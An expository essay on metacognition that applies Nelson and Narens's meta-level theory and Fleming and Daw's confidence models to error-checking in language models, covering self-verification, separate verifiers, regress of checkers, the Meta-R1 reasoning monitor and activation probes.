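The best-known account comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, who studied how people judge and manage their own learning. It has three principles:

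1. Cognitive processes divide into at least two levels. The object level does the task, and the meta-level supervises it.
2. The meta-level contains a model of the object level, which changes as the task proceeds.
3. Information flows both ways. Monitoring carries it up to the meta-level, and control carries instructions down, which start, continue or stop an action.

A student learning vocabulary, for example, monitors how well she knows a word and then decides whether to keep studying it. That decision is a form of control, and it can only be as good as the monitoring it relies on. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items.

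The relation runs one way, because the object level has no model of the meta-level. Nelson and Narens also drew arrangements that lack this structure, such as a "spylike" monitor that receives information but controls nothing. Another is a pair of department chairmen discussing their departments, where neither is above the other. A process is therefore a meta-level because of how it relates to another process, and the three principles do not require the two processes to use different parts.

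*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 computer architectures that keep a record of their own reasoning. About 54% separate an object level from a single meta-level. Nearly a fifth use a unified model, in which one level both does the task and monitors itself. One system, SALS, has five layers, each of which monitors and controls the layer below. A few use a federated model, in which several monitors watch the object level and one another.

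These figures reflect what designers prefer and don't establish what monitoring requires. They are approximate because most projects didn't specify which model they followed, so a reviewer had to classify them. Even the two-level systems often use the same machinery at both levels. Meta-AQUA, a program that interprets stories, uses the same algorithm to explain story events and failures in its own reasoning.

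### Confidence based on the evidence for a choice

Fleming and Daw (2017) formalize the problem in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. Suppose an observer watches a cloud of moving dots and must decide whether it is drifting left or right. Let *d* be 1 if the true direction is right and −1 if it is left. The observer's view is noisy, so the evidence is a number, *X*<sub>act</sub>, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *d* and standard deviation σ. The observer chooses "right" if the number is positive and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct, given the evidence available when the observer judges that choice.

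In the first-order model, *X*<sub>act</sub> determines both the choice and the confidence. If the two directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{\text{act}}|/\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the dots are moving right, σ is 1 and *X*<sub>act</sub> is −0.4. The observer wrongly chooses "left", with a confidence of 0.69. If *X*<sub>act</sub> had been −0.01, its confidence would have been 0.505. Confidence can never fall below 0.5, because evidence favouring "right" would have made the observer choose "right". A first-order observer can therefore be unsure of its choice, but can't conclude that it was probably wrong.

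Such an observer can still filter its own answers. With σ at 1, it is right 84% of the time. If it withholds every answer with confidence below 0.8, it answers 67% of the questions and gets 93% of those right. So a model can gain from self-verification even if it cannot identify any particular answer as probably wrong.

### Later evidence and a second sample

The post-decisional model lets evidence keep arriving after the choice. The observer receives a second number, *X*<sub>new</sub>, with the same mean and noise as the first, and bases its confidence on the sum:

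$$X_{\text{conf}} = X_{\text{act}} + X_{\text{new}}, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid X_{\text{conf}}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2X_{\text{conf}}/\sigma^2}}$$

If *X*<sub>new</sub> is 1.2 in the example, the sum is 0.8 and the probability of "right" is 0.83. Confidence in the original choice, "left", falls from 0.69 to 0.17, so the observer detects its error. An earlier overview, *Metacognition* (2012), describes a similar proposal, in which continued processing after a decision explains both confidence and error detection.

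Fleming and Daw's own proposal is the second-order model. Here confidence draws on a separate sample, *X*<sub>conf</sub>, which has a correlation of ρ with *X*<sub>act</sub>. The monitor has no direct access to *X*<sub>act</sub>, but it does have its own sample and the choice, *a*:

$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) \;\propto\; P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}})\; P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d)$$

The first factor is what the monitor's sample suggests about the dots. The second treats the choice as evidence, since an observer who is usually right and chose "left" gives some reason to believe "left". If both samples have a standard deviation of 1, the second factor for a choice of "left" is

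$$P(\text{left} \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d(1-\rho)+\rho X_{\text{conf}}}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Suppose the observer has chosen "left", ρ is 0.6 and *X*<sub>conf</sub> is 1.2. The monitor's sample alone gives "left" a probability of 0.08. Taking the choice into account raises this to 0.28, which is still low enough to count as a detected error. If *X*<sub>conf</sub> were zero, both directions would be equally likely given the sample alone, but confidence in "left" would be 0.69 because the observer is generally reliable. A verifier that can't follow a solution could similarly base its confidence on the generator's track record.

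The correlation determines how many errors the monitor can detect. The table gives the formula's results for an observer who is right 84% of the time, again with both standard deviations at 1. An error counts as detected if confidence falls below a half, and the last column assumes the observer then switches to the other answer.

| Correlation between samples | Errors detected | Right choices wrongly flagged | Accuracy after switching |
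|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 3% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 3% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 3% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 2% | 85% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 84% |

At a correlation of 1, the two samples are identical and the model becomes first-order again.

To detect errors, the monitor needs information about the dots that the choice didn't already reflect. A correlation below 1 doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the monitor's sample is *X*<sub>act</sub> with random noise added. If the observer chose "left", *X*<sub>act</sub> must have been negative, and every negative value favours "left". The noisy copy adds no information about the dots, so correctly computed confidence in the choice is always above a half. A noisy copy with a correlation of 0.8 would therefore detect no errors, whereas the second sample in the table detects 13% of them at a correlation of 0.9.

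Some experiments with people support the second-order model. The model predicts that people's confidence ratings will separate their right and wrong answers better after choosing than before, because the choice itself is evidence. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in a published experiment with anagrams. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a choice. Confidence was lower in the experiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

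The effect of the correlation is less settled. In a rival model of memory, a stronger correlation between the two samples makes confidence track performance better, whereas in Fleming and Daw's model it makes errors harder to detect. Fleming and Daw suggest that experiments could decide between the two models. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) also leaves open whether confidence departs from a choice because evidence keeps accumulating or because the two judgements draw on different evidence.

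### The argument for a distinct level

The models suggest an argument that self-monitoring requires a meta-level:

1. A system can detect its own error only by using information that its choice did not already use.
2. Only a distinct process can supply that information.
3. So a system can monitor itself for errors only if it has a distinct meta-level.

The first premise holds for an observer who has two options and always takes the likelier one. Language models usually have more than two possible answers. Suppose a model gives the answer "8 bags" a probability of 0.4 and six other answers 0.1 each. Its best answer is 8 bags, but the same probabilities imply that this answer is probably wrong. The model still has no reason to switch, because every other answer is less likely.

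Language models also don't always choose the most likely option. In the apple problem, a model that strongly favours "48" will still sometimes write "42". If it computes the probabilities again, they will favour "48", so it needs no new information to catch this kind of slip.

If a model instead misreads "12 rotten apples", it assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one, and recomputing the probabilities won't reveal the error. The first premise is therefore false for slips but close to true for misreadings.

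The second premise depends on what counts as new information. With moving dots, a longer look brings in more evidence. The apple problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so a second look wouldn't help a perfect reasoner, but it does help a limited one, which can work out something it hadn't before. To apply Fleming and Daw's model here, one can treat each attempt at a problem as a noisy sample of the right answer. The correlation then describes how often two attempts go wrong together.

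The same weights can produce a second sample that is at least partly independent of the first. Suppose a model has answered 7 bags and checks the answer by working backwards. Seven bags hold 42 apples, and adding the 12 rotten ones gives 54, not the 60 the shop started with. The check exposes the error without a second model or outside evidence, because the backward calculation is unlikely to fail in the same way as the original one.

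Re-reading the question can also help if the first attempt overlooked a phrase, though a model that misread the phrase will often misread it again. Changing roles helped in Tsui's experiments, where models corrected far more planted errors when the errors appeared in the user's turn. These results show that the second premise is false if a "distinct process" has to be a distinct model.

They don't show that the same weights supply much new information. Tsui's models rarely corrected their own earlier mistakes, even when those mistakes appeared in the user's turn. In the table's terms, a model's attempts at a problem it finds hard are probably highly correlated. A different model can help by lowering that correlation, though other methods can too.

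### Distinct parts, function or information

A defender of the argument could reply that a second call to the same model is a distinct process. This reading makes the second premise true but changes what the conclusion means, since "distinct" could refer to parts, function or information.

The case for distinct parts comes mainly from brain research. Fleming and Daw cite a study of patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, who did a visual task as well as other people but whose confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. This suggests that people evaluate their decisions with partly separate machinery. It doesn't show that every self-monitoring system needs separate machinery, and the second-order model doesn't require it. Fleming and Daw allow the two samples to be separate in space, time or both, so the same neurons could provide one sample and then the other.

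Distinct function is a weaker condition that a single network can meet. For example, Lee and colleagues found attention heads in their CountDown model that do checking within a single set of weights. A model can also change function between calls, as when a developer asks it to write a solution and then grade it. But this doesn't guarantee a useful check, because the model may repeat its misreading of the problem when it grades.

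The mathematics implies only that self-monitoring needs distinct information. Separate parts can provide it but don't guarantee it. Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. For some errors, a single model with a calculator has more independent information than two models without one.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that, to detect an error its first attempt made likely, a system needs information or computation that the attempt didn't use. That information or computation doesn't have to come from a separate component.

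### Two copies of one model

Suppose a developer runs two copies of a model in separate conversations. One writes solutions, and the other checks them and returns those it rejects. The copies have identical weights but still meet Nelson and Narens's third principle, because solutions flow up to the checker and instructions flow down to the writer.

Whether the same two copies of a model form two levels depends on how the developer connects them. If each wrote solutions and commented on the other's, neither would be a meta-level. If the second copy only recorded a score that nobody used, it would monitor the first without controlling it.

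Single-model self-verification is less like self-monitoring than it appears, because the checker has only the finished solution, as an outside reader would. It has no access to the computation that produced the solution, including the probabilities of the tokens that the writer rejected. It does share the writer's training and weaknesses, and the shared weaknesses make it a worse checker.

### A verifier that shares nothing with the generator

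Suppose that the verifier comes from another company and shares no training data or weights with the generator, though in practice some overlap is likely. If the verifier is also good at solving the problems, it should catch errors that a copy of the generator would miss, but it is less clear that this is self-monitoring.

One view is that a separate verifier doesn't perform self-monitoring, because it monitors another system. Similarly, a student whose teacher marks her work hasn't monitored herself, however good the marking is. Nolte and colleagues adopt definitions that support this view. They call a system cognitive if it uses models of other systems in dealing with them, and metacognitive if it uses a model of itself in dealing with itself. Under those definitions, a verifier shows cognition, not metacognition, when it judges an unrelated generator.

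Nolte and colleagues also report a stronger view from the designers of BICA, a family of unified architectures. The designers hold that if separate modules handle cognition and metacognition, the result isn't true metacognition, because cognition isn't directed at itself. On this view, a distinct meta-level is incompatible with self-monitoring.

The other answer is that the self is the whole system. Someone who puts a question to the generator and verifier together gets one answer, which the system has checked and perhaps revised. Brains may work similarly. If one region makes a decision and another evaluates it, we would still say that the person is monitoring themselves. Fleming and Daw's theory fits this view well. It describes self-evaluation as a judgement about a "coupled but distinct" decision system, made with the same computation as a judgement about another person.

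The whole-system answer may be too broad. If any checker and the thing it checks form a self, then so do the student and her teacher. A defender could require that the two parts exchange information regularly and that the verdicts change what the generator does. A stricter condition is Nelson and Narens's second principle, that the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Most verifiers don't clearly meet it, because they evaluate a solution and not the model that wrote it. Checking whether 48 ÷ 6 is 9 takes only arithmetic, but a verifier that lowers its confidence in a solution because this generator often misreads quantities is using a model of the generator.

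The two answers differ on which components count as part of the self, not on how many errors the verifier will catch, so experiments on accuracy can't settle which is right. The choice still affects what a developer can claim. In this case, it would be false to say that the generator monitors itself, but reasonable to say that the product monitors itself, provided its parts work together closely enough.

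### What checks the checker

The standard objection to a distinct meta-level is that it leads to an infinite regress. If cognition needs a separate module to monitor it, that module seems to need its own monitor, and so on. According to Nolte and colleagues, designers of unified architectures typically give this as their reason for rejecting a separate level.

The regress is a problem only if a monitor has to be monitored to be useful. A verifier can raise accuracy even if nothing has checked its verdicts, so a designer can stop at two levels and accept some undetected errors. Nelson and Narens likewise say that their framework could have more levels but that they didn't need them.

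Sometimes a third level is worth having. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* discouraged the verifier from reporting faults that didn't exist. Nolte and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that people can evaluate their own metacognition. A designer can add levels as long as each catches enough errors to be worth including, as in SALS, which has five.

The unified model doesn't need an endless series of separate monitors, because the same mechanism can check its own checks, but those checks are still limited by the information available to it. If the mechanism misreads a phrase when it solves a problem, when it checks the solution and when it reviews the check, the extra rounds will increase its confidence without improving its accuracy. A series of separate monitors has the same weakness if they all misread the phrase.

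In the federated model, monitors form a loop instead of a chain. They check one another, so if one becomes faulty, the others may detect its abnormal behaviour. This works as long as the monitors don't all fail in the same way, which again depends on how independent they are.

A chain of checks can also end with a checker that is sound for the property it tests. If Lean accepts a proof, using another language model to check whether the steps follow adds nothing useful, although the formal statement still has to match the original problem.

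### A reasoning model with a separate monitor

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta-R1* that reasoning models lack a dedicated meta-level, and they build one using Nelson and Narens's theory. In their system, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 3 billion weights supervises a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion as it solves the problem.

The small model first lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and any constraints. It also rates the difficulty, which determines the reasoning strategy and the maximum length. A program then counts certain words, such as "assume" or "wait", in each chunk of the reasoning. If a count is unusually high, or if too many chunks have passed without a check, the small model looks for errors and unproductive reasoning. If it finds any, the system inserts the small model's advice into the reasoning model's output, and the reasoning continues from there.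 If the reasoning reaches the maximum length, the system forces a final answer.

The table gives the percentage of right answers on three mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens used.

| Reasoning model | Monitor | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MATH | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | None | 94.2 | 64.4 | 93.5 | 5,691 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 95.9 | 66.7 | 94.5 | 3,831 |
| 14B | 3B | 96.2 | 70.0 | 94.8 | 3,941 |
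| 32B | None | 95.6 | 72.0 | 94.5 | 4,588 |
| 32B | 1.5B | 96.3 | 73.3 | 95.0 | 3,302 |
| 32B | 3B | 96.5 | 76.7 | 95.2 | 3,478 |

The monitor raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points and cut the number of tokens by 24% to 33%. The token savings are more impressive than the accuracy gains. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain on it, 5.6 points, amounts to fewer than two problems. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 27.3%" matches a comparison with a different method, which scored 55.0% on AIME with the 14B model. A rise from 55.0% to 70.0% is 15 points, or 27.3% of the lower score.

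Dong and colleagues also removed one stage at a time from the 14B system with the smaller monitor. Removing monitoring during the reasoning lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 94.5% on GSM8K and from 94.5% to 93.8% on MATH. Removing planning or early stopping lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Monitoring therefore accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy, while the other two stages account for the reduction in tokens.

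These results don't show that the monitor has to be a separate model. A fair test would have the 14B model supervise itself, in a fresh context and with the same instructions. Weak verifiers are usually poor at detecting strong generators' mistakes, so it is surprising that a 1.5B model could find many errors in a 14B reasoner's work. Monitors larger than 3B brought little or no further benefit. Part of the gain might come from the interruption itself, much as adding "Wait" helped the models in Tsui's experiments. Inserting the same generic advice at the same points would test this.

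*Meta-R1* also departs from Nelson and Narens's theory, in which the object level has no model of the meta-level. Dong and colleagues tell the reasoning model in advance about the advice it will receive. This probably helps the model treat the inserted words as guidance and not as its own reasoning, since a language model continues whatever text it has.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, propose that monitoring should start before the model writes anything. They argue that systems that generate first and verify later often commit to a poor approach and rarely recover. They translate Nelson and Narens's theory, and a related one by the psychologist John Flavell, into algorithms that assess a task's difficulty and choose a strategy before generating an answer. They present no experiments, so the proposal remains untested. Removing the planning stage from *Meta-R1* lowered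 accuracy by 0.2 and 0.3 points, which gives the proposal only slight support.

### Monitoring activations

A monitor could also use a model's activations, which contain information that the finished text may lack. The probes that predict whether an intermediate answer is correct use activations from outside the model. A probe resembles Nelson and Narens's spy until a developer uses its output to stop or redirect the reasoning. The model is monitoring its own activations only if its later processing uses the information in them.

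Experiments that alter activations, such as those by Lee and colleagues and by Tsui, come closer to showing this. The models checked or corrected their work differently even though the preceding text stayed the same. So internal states can affect whether a model continues or goes back, which is a kind of control within one network.

That still doesn't show that a model can report on its internal states. When the CountDown model wrote "this works", it was describing the numbers in the puzzle, not its activations. A stricter test is to change the activations without changing the text, then ask the model whether anything is different. Trials without a change would measure how often the model falsely reports one. As with the probes, a second model that reads the same text would serve as a control.

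Nelson and Narens compare human introspection to a telescope that distorts what it shows. They treat people's reports about themselves as data to explain, not as accurate descriptions. The distortions matter because a person may act on an inaccurate report. The same approach applies to a model's statement that it is unsure, which is useful if it predicts errors, whatever process produced it.

### Monitoring and consciousness

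None of these tests measures consciousness. Nolte and colleagues use the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between the felt quality of an experience and a representation that a system can use. Tasting something spicy is an example of the first. An example of the second is the stored fact that the food is spicy, which a cook can use in deciding to add yoghurt. Their review covers only the second, as do Fleming and Daw's equations, which require only samples and probabilities.

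People can also monitor a judgement without being aware of what it was about. Fleming and Daw discuss blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can identify things they say they can't see. They often have little idea which of their answers are right, but some develop a hunch that an answer was correct while still reporting no visual experience. Likewise, a language model that detects its own error has passed a functional test, but this doesn't establish whether it experiences anything.
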